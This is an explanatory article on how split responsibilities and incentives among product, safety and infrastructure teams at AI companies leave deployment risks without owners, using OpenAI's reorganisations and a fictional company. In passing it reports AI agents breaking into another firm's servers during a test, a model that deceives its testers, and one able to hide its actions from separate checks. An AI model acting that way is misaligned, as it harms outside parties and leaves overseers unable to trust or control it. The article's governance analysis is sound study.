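# Divided responsibility and conflicting incentives among product, safety and infrastructure teams in AI deployment

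## The teams behind a deployed model and what each controls

Responsibility for a deployed AI model is divided when several teams at one company share the work of training, checking, selling and running it, and no single team sees or controls everything that keeps it safe. These models are mostly large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. The company usually has a product team, which decides what users get and when, and which managers tend to judge on launches, usage and revenue. Its safety teams test for harm, write rules for the model's behaviour, build protections and investigate misuse. Its infrastructure team runs the underlying computers, software and security.

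The work has to be divided because few people can both train a model and track down a fraud ring, but dividing it creates weak points. A *seam* is a point where responsibility passes from one team to another and a risk can be left with no one. At a hospital shift change, for example, a patient can miss a dose if the day nurse leaves it to the night nurse, who assumes it has already been given. *Incentive misalignment* means that a team is rewarded for results that differ from what the company or the public needs from it. For example, a courier firm that pays drivers by the parcel rewards speed over care, so drivers may leave parcels out in the rain.

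### From training to daily use

To update a chat assistant, the research team usually takes an existing base model and trains it further, a step called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The team first gives the model good replies to imitate. Then it has the model write replies, scores them with several reward signals (whether they are correct, safe and liked by users) and adjusts the model towards the replies that score higher. Whoever sets the relative weight of those signals probably has more influence on the assistant's manner than anyone later in the process. OpenAI also tests many small adjustments separately before combining them into one update, so someone has to be responsible for the combined update as well as for each adjustment.

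The research team can change almost anything in the model, but at this point it has only scores and sample replies to go by, since the new version has no real users. If the team runs late, it uses more computing time. The delay affects the evaluators who come next more, because the launch date often stays the same and they have less time to test.

Evaluators test candidate versions of the model. OpenAI's checks include automated question sets, long hands-on sessions by experienced staff, safety tests and finally an A/B test, which gives two versions to two random groups of users and compares the results. Evaluation can also start during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers tests on several snapshots of the unfinished model, including one without any safeguards (measures that prevent or detect harm). Anthropic ran most of the tests itself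 and used outside testers' findings in its launch decision.

Evaluators see how the model behaves in tests but usually can't change it. Their influence depends on whether a test is launch-blocking, meaning that a failure stops the release, or whether failures are only recorded. Up to May 2025, OpenAI's launch-blocking tests dealt mostly with malicious users, while it used its tests for invented facts and deception mainly to track progress.

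Sometimes a finding reaches people who can act on it at once. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a tool that lets Claude operate a computer. Tests before launch indicated that the tool could help spammers, so before releasing it Anthropic built new detection methods and an option to disable the tool for suspect accounts. A delay like this makes the product team miss its launch date, which puts pressure on the evaluators. The newsletter aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, quotes a 2026 memo in which OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened accordingly.

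The launch decision brings the results together. A *launch gate* is a review that a model or feature must pass before release. *Decision rights* are written rules on who may approve, delay, stop or restart something. For example, a public pool's rules may let any lifeguard clear the water without asking but let only the manager reopen it.

For the gravest risks, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths in one incident, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* bars deployment if the risk that remains after safeguards is too high, until the company has added enough protection. Staff must also write down why they accept the remaining risk and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. OpenAI assigns legal compliance to two of its companies, one for California's law and one for the European Union's code of practice. This establishes who answers to a regulator,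 but not whom an engineer should call about an urgent problem outside working hours.

At this stage the product team sees the launch calendar, the A/B results and customers' requests, and a delayed launch visibly counts against it. The problems caused by launching too early tend to fall instead on users, the support desk, misuse investigators and the on-call engineer.

The infrastructure team then puts the approved version on the servers that answer customers. It watches load, errors, speed and cost, and usually has little reason to read conversations. Yet it controls much of the model's safety, because many safeguards run outside the model. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and differ only in their safeguards. Fable, which is for general use, has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity.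 Anthropic relaxes some of these in Mythos for vetted customers. Written instructions can also act as safeguards. Anthropic found that the safety instructions it places before each conversation on its own website improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

Such measures have to cover every route to the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* concerns a route where one was missing. The measures also cost money to run. Anthropic's filters, which are themselves AI models, process trillions of tokens (fragments of words), and the company has to limit both the extra computing and the number of harmless conversations they interrupt. When a launch slips, the infrastructure team may have to hold machines in reserve for it. The team also receives the complaints when a safeguard slows the service.

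Once the update is in use, product analysts and safety staff usually both monitor it. Product analysts follow ratings and usage metrics, such as the share of users who return the next day. Safety staff follow alerts from the filters and look for patterns that no single conversation reveals; Anthropic does this partly by summarizing interactions and searching the summaries for suspicious accounts. Misuse investigators can then warn a user, close an account or have extra instructions added to the model's prompt, but they must ask the people who train the model to change the model itself. While investigators wait, the misuse continues to harm its victims, but if they act too fast, honest customers lose their accounts. Closing an account also lowers the product team's usage figures, whether or not the customer was honest.

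Incident response contains harm that has already begun. OpenAI lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press among the ways it may learn of an incident. It keeps separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents, which is sensible, but an event that falls under both requires coordination between them. The responders' main tool is often a rollback to the previous version, which takes longer than outsiders imagine. In April 2025, OpenAI needed about 24 hours to withdraw a GPT-4o update that flattered users. Delay during an incident prolongs the harm to people, whereas delay before a launch sets back the product team.

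### Several safety teams and two kinds of infrastructure

"Safety approved it" is ambiguous because a company may divide safety work among several teams. The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* summarises 2026 court testimony about the company's teams by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who leads the safety panel of OpenAI's board. One team works on guardrails and evaluations, and another on the company's framework for catastrophic risks. An alignment team helps to train models towards human values, a model policy team writes the rules of behaviour, and further teams carry out investigations. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap separates security (preventing theft or sabotage of models), safeguards (preventing dangerous use), alignment (ensuring that models do not cause harm of their own accord) and policy, which there means proposals to governments. Elsewhere, "policy"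 often means the rules for users.

These groups have different knowledge and different powers. An alignment researcher may understand why a model deceives its testers but have no say over its release. A security engineer can cut off a server but may never have read the rules for the model's behaviour. In a small company, each group may be only a few people. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one firm listed three AI safety engineers and one person for product safety. A staff of four has fewer internal divisions than a staff of 200, but also fewer people to do the work described above.

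Companies also change how they divide these responsibilities. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Chen said this was meant to give safety work an earlier and more direct part in launch decisions. Soon afterwards the company assigned biological and cyber risks to separate senior staff within existing teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) treats this as the end of the preparedness team, which had assessed such risks together. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says the leaders for each subject report to its head of safety. Specialists who sit with the engineers probably hear of changes sooner, but someone above them then needs to take responsibility for risks that span several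 subjects.

Research on the wider industry has produced similar findings. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies and found that companies had created more specialised roles for responsible AI work, but support remained uneven and it was often unclear who was in charge of documentation. Most of the studies relied on interviews, largely with Americans, so they describe staff experiences but do not measure how often harm follows.

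"Infrastructure" is similarly broad, covering both the systems that serve customers and the research clusters where staff train and test models. Safeguards on customer systems do not automatically extend to the clusters, and testers sometimes remove them to measure what a model can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company had expanded its monitoring to most internal use of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. A model can do harm before it reaches any launch gate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how on-call staff let a test continue in June, weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

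### Three failures that look alike

Suppose that for a month an assistant has been telling some users to stop taking their medicine, even though someone at the company noticed. Any of three failures inside the company could have caused this, though each would look like negligence from outside. Fixing one would do little to fix the others.

Perhaps no team was responsible for the risk. The evaluators had finished when the model launched, the misuse investigators found no misuser, and the product analysts saw healthy usage, so each team can show that it did its job. In a letter to Anthropic published by Rep. Casar's office, US lawmakers asked whether anyone collected network logs from certain test environments and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". Their question does not establish that nobody was responsible, but any inquiry has to begin with it.

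In other cases, the risk had an owner who lacked the authority to act on it. A named person in the model behaviour team wrote the warning and asked for a rollback but could not order one. The record typically contains a series of well-argued messages to people who were not required to reply. Appointing another owner would not solve this, because the problem is the lack of authority.

In the remaining case, the owner was formally responsible and had the power to act, but had an incentive not to. A rollback would have meant missing a quarterly target or disrupting a colleague's launch. The records in such cases often look excellent, with every postponement explained. The problem shows in a pattern of decisions that nearly always favour whatever the owner is rewarded for. A single wrong decision is weak evidence of this, because honest people also misjudge ambiguous warnings.

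Three questions usually distinguish the cases: who was supposed to act, whether that person could have stopped the harm alone on the day, and what they would have lost by stopping it. A real incident can involve more than one of these failures, and a company that assigns an unwanted risk to a junior employee has turned the first failure into the second.

### An invented company

Marlow is a fictional company with a chat assistant that answers 10 million requests a day. An update is due in 15 working days, with five for post-training, six for evaluation, one for the launch review and three for moving customers over in stages. If post-training takes eight days and the due date doesn't change, evaluation gets three days instead of six. Marlow divides the work as follows, and two of the rows leave gaps where a risk can be missed.

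| Stage | Who does the work | Who decides | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Research team | Head of research | Evaluation and product teams |
| Evaluation | Evaluation team | Head of safety | Research and product teams |
| Launch decision | Product manager collects the results | Head of product | All teams |
| Serving | Infrastructure team | Head of infrastructure | Product team |
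| Monitoring | Product analysts (usage, ratings); misuse team (filter alerts) | The two teams together | Heads of product and safety |
| Misuse enforcement | Misuse team | Head of the misuse team | Customer support, legal team |
| Incident response | Engineer on call | Incident lead on duty, who may order a rollback | Heads of product, safety and infrastructure |

The decision in the launch row does have an owner with the power to make it, although the incentives are a concern because Marlow pays its head of product partly for launches.

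Suppose the update gives dangerous medical advice in one reply out of 100,000. If the evaluators try 2,000 prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, they have about a 2% chance of seeing the fault. An A/B test that sends 1% of requests to the new version handles 100,000 requests a day and produces about one such reply, too few to show up in an average rating. After the full launch, users receive about 100 of these replies a day.

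Those 100 replies show a gap in the monitoring row. The analysts have no reason to react because usage hasn't fallen, and the misuse team has no case because no one is misusing the assistant. "The two teams together" can decide, which in practice lets each wait for the other. The serving row has the other gap. Marlow's filters run on the servers, but the head of infrastructure has to tell only the product team about changes to them. If a tenth of the traffic moves to new machines without the filters, a million requests a day go unchecked, and the misuse team, which relies on the filters' alerts, sees only that there are fewer of them.

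## Giving each risk an owner

Marlow can close both gaps by naming a *risk owner* for each, a person who is responsible for one risk and has the means to act on it. Other people will still write the medical tests and retrain the model, but everyone will know who has to decide what to do when a warning arrives.

Confusion about who owns a risk predates ChatGPT. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews held that summer with 30 people at six companies who assessed or managed the social and ethical risks of machine-learning systems. One product manager described data sets that staff use to provoke a system into failing. The manager could not say whether the research team or the managers of the products that relied on such a data set should check that it represented the people it was supposed to represent. An ethics analyst said that the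 team assessing a component may have no power to act on what it finds. Where ethics reviews were optional for product teams, coverage was patchy.

The researchers found their interviewees through professional contacts and recommendations, mostly at large companies in North America. The interviews therefore show that experienced staff ran into this problem, but not how common it was.

### From a list of risks to a list of names

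The procedure starts with a list of risks, which companies draw up in different ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), Meta defines catastrophic outcomes and then works out which chains of events could produce them. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is organised around dangerous capabilities, such as offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. OpenAI uses four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model.

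These lists cover the gravest risks. Marlow's bad medical advice, which harms people one at a time, doesn't fit well in any of them, so a company needs its own longer list. Rismani and colleagues showed their interviewees two safety engineering methods that can help write one.

In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, staff list what each part of a system does and how it could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. Marlow might give the medical fault 9 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 9 for detection, for a product of 243. A crash of the whole service might get 3, 5 and 1, for a product of 15. The scores are guesses, but they make it harder for staff to overlook that the medical fault can go unnoticed for months, while a crash is obvious immediately.

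System Theoretic Process Analysis is better at finding gaps between teams' responsibilities. Staff draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back to them. For each action, they then ask what would happen if someone omitted it, did it wrongly or did it at the wrong time. At Marlow, the infrastructure team controls the filters but the misuse team receives the alerts, so the team that could switch the filters back on would not notice that they were off. The interviewees thought both methods could add structure to their work, but they had heard only about five minutes' explanation of each, and none was an expert in safety engineering.

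xAI (2026) notes in its framework that risk domains may overlap, which is a reason to assign particular scenarios as well as broad headings. If an AI agent breaks into another firm's servers during a test, the event is both a cyberattack and a loss of control, and two owners could each leave it to the other.

Every risk gets one owner, because if there were two, each could reasonably expect the other to act. A single owner can fall ill or misjudge a warning, so the company also names a deputy to cover absences and has someone more senior, or a board committee, review the owner's judgement without becoming a second owner.

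Often more than one person could reasonably own a risk. The head of Marlow's misuse team worries most about missing filters but can't see the servers. The head of infrastructure can see them and shut down an unfiltered machine within minutes, but is also responsible for speed and cost. Marlow chooses the head of infrastructure, because giving that person information is easier than giving the head of the misuse team control of the servers. The misuse team keeps its own count of alerts as a check.

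The owner of a risk also needs the means to manage it. In its model framework for AI companies, METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the allocation of resources directly after the definition of responsibilities. At Marlow, for example, the deputy head of safety owns the medical risk and has two reviewers. About 100 dangerous replies a day are scattered among 10 million. If the reviewers together read 500 replies a day, picked at random, they will find a dangerous one about every 200 days. If a simple filter first selected the 2% of replies that concern health, and these included all the dangerous ones, the same reviewers would find one about every four days. The deputy head needs that filter more than a third reviewer, but only the infrastructure team can install it.

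Authority needs checking too. The deputy head of safety cannot retrain the model, but on the day it may be enough to replace its medical answers with advice to see a doctor. Marlow's list of owners now begins like this, with a person's name beside each post:

| Risk | Owner | Information | Staff | May do without asking | Deputy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical advice in ordinary use | Deputy head of safety | Daily sample of health replies | Two reviewers | Replace medical answers with a referral for 24 hours | Head of evaluation |
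| Requests that bypass the filters | Head of infrastructure | Hourly count of unfiltered requests | One engineer, part-time | Take the machines out of service | Engineer on call |
| Fraud with the assistant's help | Head of the misuse team | Filter alerts, victims' reports | Four investigators | Suspend accounts | Senior investigator |

Finally, Marlow has to keep the list up to date. If the list has 12 risks and owners stay for 18 months on average, there will be eight handovers a year even without a reorganisation. A departing owner should write down the open problems and any promises that other teams have made, and the successor should accept the risk in writing. Until then, the departing owner's manager owns the risk.

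A reorganisation is harder to handle because it can leave a risk's owner on the list without the information, staff or authority the role needs. The deputy head of safety, for example, might keep the title but lose both reviewers to another department. After any reorganisation, someone should check again that the owner of each affected risk has all three, and search the company's rules for references to posts that no longer exist.

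### Where to put the safety staff

Risk owners rely on safety staff. A company can put these staff in a central team, in the teams that build and ship products, or split them between the two.

A central team can look at all the results for a model side by side, which matters because dangers can combine. A model that is fairly good at hacking and fairly good at hiding its actions might pass a separate test of each and still be dangerous. Central staff can also defend an unwelcome finding more easily, since their manager has no launch to deliver and their colleagues are not all waiting to ship. In Rismani and colleagues' interviews, the people who raised risks often sat outside the research and product teams, away from launch incentives. That distance also meant they first had to persuade the teams that could change the product. The Next Web describes the same weakness in a central function,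 which can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on.

Embedded staff hear about a change while it is still a proposal. They know what went into the training data and which shortcuts the engineers took, and they can often get a fault fixed in an afternoon. A central reviewer who finds the same fault two days before launch has to ask for a delay. OpenAI's Mark Chen made a similar argument in July 2026 for putting safety teams under research. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026), critics replied that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less leverage to delay or block a product. Embedding also requires enough specialists. If a company has six specialists and eight building teams, at least two teams will have none unless the specialists divide their time.

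In a mixed design, specialists work in the building teams while a smaller central group keeps the list of risks, assesses risks that span several subjects and settles disagreements. OpenAI (2025) described such an arrangement, in which a preparedness team forecast catastrophic risks, research teams worked on reliability and alignment, and platform safety teams wrote the usage policies, monitored models in use and shared what they learned with the other teams. Google divides the work by what it is launching. Google (2026) explains that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves new models, while the many applications built on them go through their own central expert reviews and forums.

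The best argument for having both central and embedded safety staff is that repairing a model and judging it are different jobs, and someone who has spent two months fixing a fault is badly placed to declare it fixed. But combining them creates more boundaries between teams than either arrangement alone, and an embedded specialist may have two managers who want different things. The combination probably suits a large company best, provided that the list records whether each owner works in the central team or a building team. A company with four safety staff is better off keeping them together and sending them to the building teams' planning meetings.

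### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI is the main case here because it has reorganized its safety staff so often. In 2023 it announced Superalignment, a team meant to find ways to control AI systems more capable than all humans combined, and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

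In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated that resignations had cut the staff working on the long-term safety of very capable AI from about 30 to about 16. He added that some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could pursue similar projects. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing safe systems.

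OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which OpenAI means autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.) Part of the team's work went to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, according to Fortune (2024), but Brundage did not say where the other staff would go. An outsider could therefore trace only some of the work to a new owner. The rest may well have had owners too, but nobody had named them publicly.

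OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months, and confirmed that the members had moved to other roles (Ropek, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, 2026). The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. By mid-August he had left the company, as had Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams there (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026).

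The Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, had more formal duties. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also put the team in charge of safety drills and had it help arrange outside audits. The team's leaders changed often. Aleksander Mądry, who set it up in 2023, moved to another research role the following year (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*). Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and left the post in 2025. That December the company was advertising for a new head to develop threat models, run evaluations and set risk thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Dylan Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February 2026 and held the post for about five months.

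The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this. The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, the company's president, as saying the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) carries a correction and an apology. Engadget said it now understood that the only change to the team was Scandinaro's departure from the post. The Next Web published OpenAI's denial above its own article, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first, and noted that the Financial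 Times had not withdrawn its report.

Nobody disputes that the work continues or that separate senior people lead the main subjects, but there is disagreement about whether they still form one team. For ownership, the team's name matters less than whether someone combines the work on these subjects. At OpenAI that person is Jain, who under the July reorganisation reports to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, according to WIRED.

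Of the four categories in OpenAI's own framework, the three subjects in its reply cover cyberattacks, most of the weapons category and one part of loss of control. OpenAI named no lead for manipulation. It may have left this out only because the press statement was short, since Jain could own the risk directly. OpenAI also expects to deal with manipulation mainly by monitoring models after release, which other teams do. An outside assessor would want to ask OpenAI who owns the risk.

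These events can't show whether OpenAI's models became safer or more dangerous. The company was also training new models faster and changing its leaders, so no one can isolate the effect of the teams' structure. The break-in at Hugging Face happened while the Preparedness team still existed under its own head, so the change at the end of July did not cause it. The break-in also doesn't prove that a central team is useless, because nobody knows what else the team prevented. In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's hacking abilities, so someone could still slow development, but the company has not said who.

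David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, argued after leaving that the company was failing to take the care he thought necessary, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. Former staff know things that outsiders don't, so his account deserves weight as evidence of pressure inside the company. It is much weaker evidence about team structure, because his complaint was about the rush from one launch to the next, and people who leave and speak out are more likely than their colleagues to be dissatisfied.

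OpenAI ended or rearranged four teams in 26 months, and each time someone had to take over half-finished tests, unresolved warnings and agreements with other departments. The company may have handled these handovers carefully, but it has published little that would let an outsider follow a risk from one owner to the next.

### Ownership in published frameworks

Anthropic puts one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of its whole policy on catastrophic risk, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The officer approves relevant decisions on developing and deploying models, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy and receives reports of violations. The officer also checks whether the work has enough resources, a duty that companies can easily forget to assign.

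Because the officer has so much responsibility, it matters who oversees them. Anthropic's staff can also report a suspected breach to at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and if the complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The officer's role covers several different dangers, from biological weapons to sabotage by AI systems, so each still needs someone below the officer who is responsible for it. An engineer with an urgent concern about one of these dangers needs to know who that person is more than who the officer is.

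Google DeepMind relies more on groups with named leaders. Its *Responsibility & Safety* lists a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice president for responsibility. The council evaluates projects against the company's principles and advises the research and product teams. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads a separate AGI Safety Council. Groups like these bring together knowledge that no single person has, but a fault can appear between meetings, so each risk still needs somebody who can act before the next one.

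In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a section on governance to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, finds the section thin and criticises the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement.

OpenAI's governance framework lists the executives who may propose changes to it, including the Head of Safety Systems and the Head of Preparedness. OpenAI (2026) announced the framework in May, and by July Scandinaro had left the post of Head of Preparedness. Several other executives can also propose changes, so that right doesn't depend on one person. But when a post also carries duties, a reorganisation can leave no one responsible for them.

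Microsoft's framework has a chapter on governance, which covers the decision to deploy a model, oversight and reporting. A company could name an owner for each outcome on Meta's list or each domain on xAI's. A useful exercise with any of these frameworks is to pick one risk and look for the post responsible for it, the post's budget and the person who takes over when the post is vacant. A company may reasonably keep individual names out of a public document, but its staff should be able to find them within a minute.

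### Signs of a missing owner

A quick way to check whether a risk has an owner is to ask three people in different teams, separately, who owns it. If they give three different names, name a committee, or say "we all do", the risk probably has no owner.

Other signs are in the paperwork. The list of owners may still include someone who left in the spring. The minutes of four meetings in a row may list the same problem for further discussion. Two teams may each describe a risk as covered because of the other's work. An executive who owns almost every risk is also a warning sign. At Marlow, a head of safety who owned all 12 risks and worked a 40-hour week would have little more than three hours a week for each, even with no other duties.

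Sometimes a risk has an owner, but the owner is the last to hear about an incident. An owner who learns of one from a journalist either lacks the right information or is unknown to the people who have it. This can happen once anywhere, but a second time with the same risk is reason to review that risk's whole row in the list.

A drill can reveal problems that don't show up in the paperwork. Marlow could send its medical-risk owner a realistic warning, marked as a test, on a Saturday evening and time how long someone with the power to restrict the medical answers takes to respond. At 100 dangerous replies a day, leaving a real warning unanswered for 36 hours, until Monday morning, would allow about 150 more.

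## Finding out what each team is rewarded for

Marlow's drill tests whether the risk owner answers a warning. But an owner can answer within minutes and still do nothing, because restricting the medical answers would spoil a launch or a quarterly target. A company can find out in advance who faces that choice. For each team that works on the model, someone writes down the team's targets, what gets its members promoted, what managers blame it for and who sets its budget. The same person then checks which of the safety tasks the company relies on burden the team without rewarding it. Conscientious staff may do these tasks anyway, but will probably neglect them first in a busy month.

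### How to ask

Targets are the easiest incentives to identify, since most companies write them down every quarter or year. It is harder to find out what gets people promoted, because written promotion policies usually emphasize care and teamwork whatever happens in practice. What managers wrote in support of the last five people they promoted is better evidence. If all five cases describe launches and none describes a sensible delay, the rest of the team will have noticed that launches are what get rewarded.

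One way to find out who gets blamed is to read the reviews of recent incidents and ask whom senior managers called first. The head of infrastructure probably gets a call within minutes of an outage, while a filter can be missing for a month without anyone getting a call. It also helps to ask what each team has to show to get more budget for staff or machines. A safety team whose budget depends on the head of product has a reason to keep that person happy, even if the team has no sales targets.

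A team's manager knows the work best but has a stake in the answers, and staff may not want to tell their own manager that nobody takes the official goals seriously. Someone from finance or internal audit will hear franker answers but need longer to understand them. Marlow chooses an internal auditor, who spends an hour each with the manager and two other members of every team, or 18 hours for six teams. The auditor repeats the interviews when the company sets new annual targets or reorganises. If the manager says that quality comes first but both engineers say the launch date does, the auditor records the launch date.

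### Launches, uptime and tests

In product teams, launches can decide who gets promoted. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) quotes a product manager who wanted a promotion but could not get a product out, saying that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Usage targets can also be very precise. According to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Musk promoted a metric called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting while pushing to make the company's chatbot, Grok, more popular. Insiders told the same newspaper that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to heise online's *Media report*. Staff at such a company can probably tell which results matter without a written policy.

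Infrastructure teams answer for cost, speed and uptime, the share of the time that a service is working. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, by reliability engineers from Google, describes a "structural conflict of incentives" between developers, who want to launch features and attract users, and operations staff, whose goal used to be zero outages. Operations staff won't necessarily side with the safety team, though, because any change to a running service can break it, including a new safeguard. An assistant that gives dangerous advice can also meet all the infrastructure team's targets if it is fast, cheap to run and always available.

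Preventing failures also takes resources. Google's *Embracing Risk* divides the resources needed for reliability into spare machines and the time of engineers who reduce risk instead of building something users can see. Safeguards require both.

Safety teams can count the tests they finish and the papers they publish, but not the incidents they prevent. Suppose a company with a weak safety team has a public incident every two years on average, at random times, and a good team would halve that rate. The weak team would still have no incidents in 61% of years, compared with 78% for the good team. A year without incidents is therefore poor evidence of good work, and an evaluator who wants a promotion is better off finishing more tests.

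The number of finished tests is also a doubtful measure. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. The developers found it hard to get different raters to agree on what counts as unsafe, and were unsure how to handle doubts about whether results would hold in real use. Five interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, but both would make it hard to judge a safety team by its scores.

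Safety teams are also under pressure to meet launch dates. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that companies design their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready, when they should be trying to find as many failures as possible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or give approval early. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) attributes the pressure to competition between companies, which leads them to treat safety work as friction. These arguments are based on how companies are organised, so an auditor can use them to decide what pressure to look for, but not to estimate how often staff give in to it.

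Marlow's auditor ends up with this list:

| Team | Targets | What earns promotion | What brings blame | Who sets the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Launch dates, daily users, revenue | A successful launch | Missed dates, falling usage | Chief executive |
| Infrastructure | Cost per request, speed, uptime | Large savings | Outages, slow replies | Head of finance |
| Evaluation | Tests finished before the launch review | Papers, new test methods | Late objections, faults that reach the press | Head of safety |
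| Misuse | Cases closed | Breaking up a large fraud ring | Closing honest customers' accounts | Head of safety |

### Looking for the unrewarded task

The auditor now asks how each safety task would affect the results of the team that has to do it. The infrastructure team, for example, has to install the health filter that Marlow's deputy head of safety needs. Running the filter on 10 million replies a day, at $0.0002 each, would cost $2,000 a day. The infrastructure team spends $4 per thousand requests, or $40,000 a day. Its target for the year is to cut that by 5%, or $2,000 a day, which is the same amount the filter would add.

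The filter would therefore cancel out the whole saving, and the team would get no credit for the dangerous replies it helped reviewers find. The filter can arrive late even if the head of infrastructure does not oppose it, because every other job on the team's list counts towards something the team is rewarded for.

The research team also isn't rewarded for one of its tasks, finishing post-training on time. If it runs late, it gets a better model but leaves the evaluators less time. Other safety tasks need much less watching. For example, the infrastructure team will gladly block automated sign-ups by fraudsters because fake accounts use up machines.

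If every row of the list could have come from the company's statement of values, the auditor has probably recorded what people are supposed to care about rather than what they are rewarded for. A list with no unrewarded safety tasks is also suspicious. But an unrewarded task hasn't necessarily been neglected, so the auditor still has to check whether staff did the work.

### A model of workers with several tasks

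Rewarding one task can damage another. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure workers' output well. One of their examples is a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested.

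Holmstrom and Milgrom model a worker who divides attention among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Pay affects both how hard the worker tries and which tasks get the effort. They assume that people enjoy working up to a point, and so will do some work without a bonus. Below that point, people don't mind how they divide their time, so they are willing to divide it as the employer asks.

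A small example applies this to an AI company. Staff give 4 units of effort without any bonus. If their total effort, E, goes above 4, they lose (E − 4)²/2 through tiredness and fewer free evenings. Each unit of launch work is worth 1 to the company. The first two units of safety work are worth 3 each, and further units are worth nothing. The yield is the value of the work minus the staff's loss from the extra effort. The bonus cancels out because the company pays exactly what the staff receive.

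With flat pay, the manager asks for an even split. Two units of launch work are worth 2 and two units of safety work are worth 6, so the yield is 8.

Now the company pays a bonus of 1 for each unit of launch work. Staff add effort until the cost to them of a little more, E − 4 per unit, equals the bonus, which happens when E is 5. Safety work earns no bonus, so all five units go into launches. They are worth 5, and subtracting the 0.5 cost of the extra effort leaves a yield of 4.5.

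If the company pays the same bonus for both kinds of work, staff again do 5 units of work, but they no longer prefer one task to the other. The manager asks for 3 units of launch work and 2 of safety work, worth 9 in total, and the yield is 8.5.

| Pay | Launch work | Safety work | Value of the work | Cost of extra effort | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Bonus on launch work | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
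| Bonus on both | 3 | 2 | 9 | 0.5 | 8.5 |

The launch bonus makes staff work harder and cuts the yield by almost half. A manager who looks only at launches would see them rise from 2 to 5 and call the bonus a success. A smaller bonus is no safer here. At 0.1 per unit, staff give 4.1 units of effort, still all of it to launches, and the yield is about 4.1.

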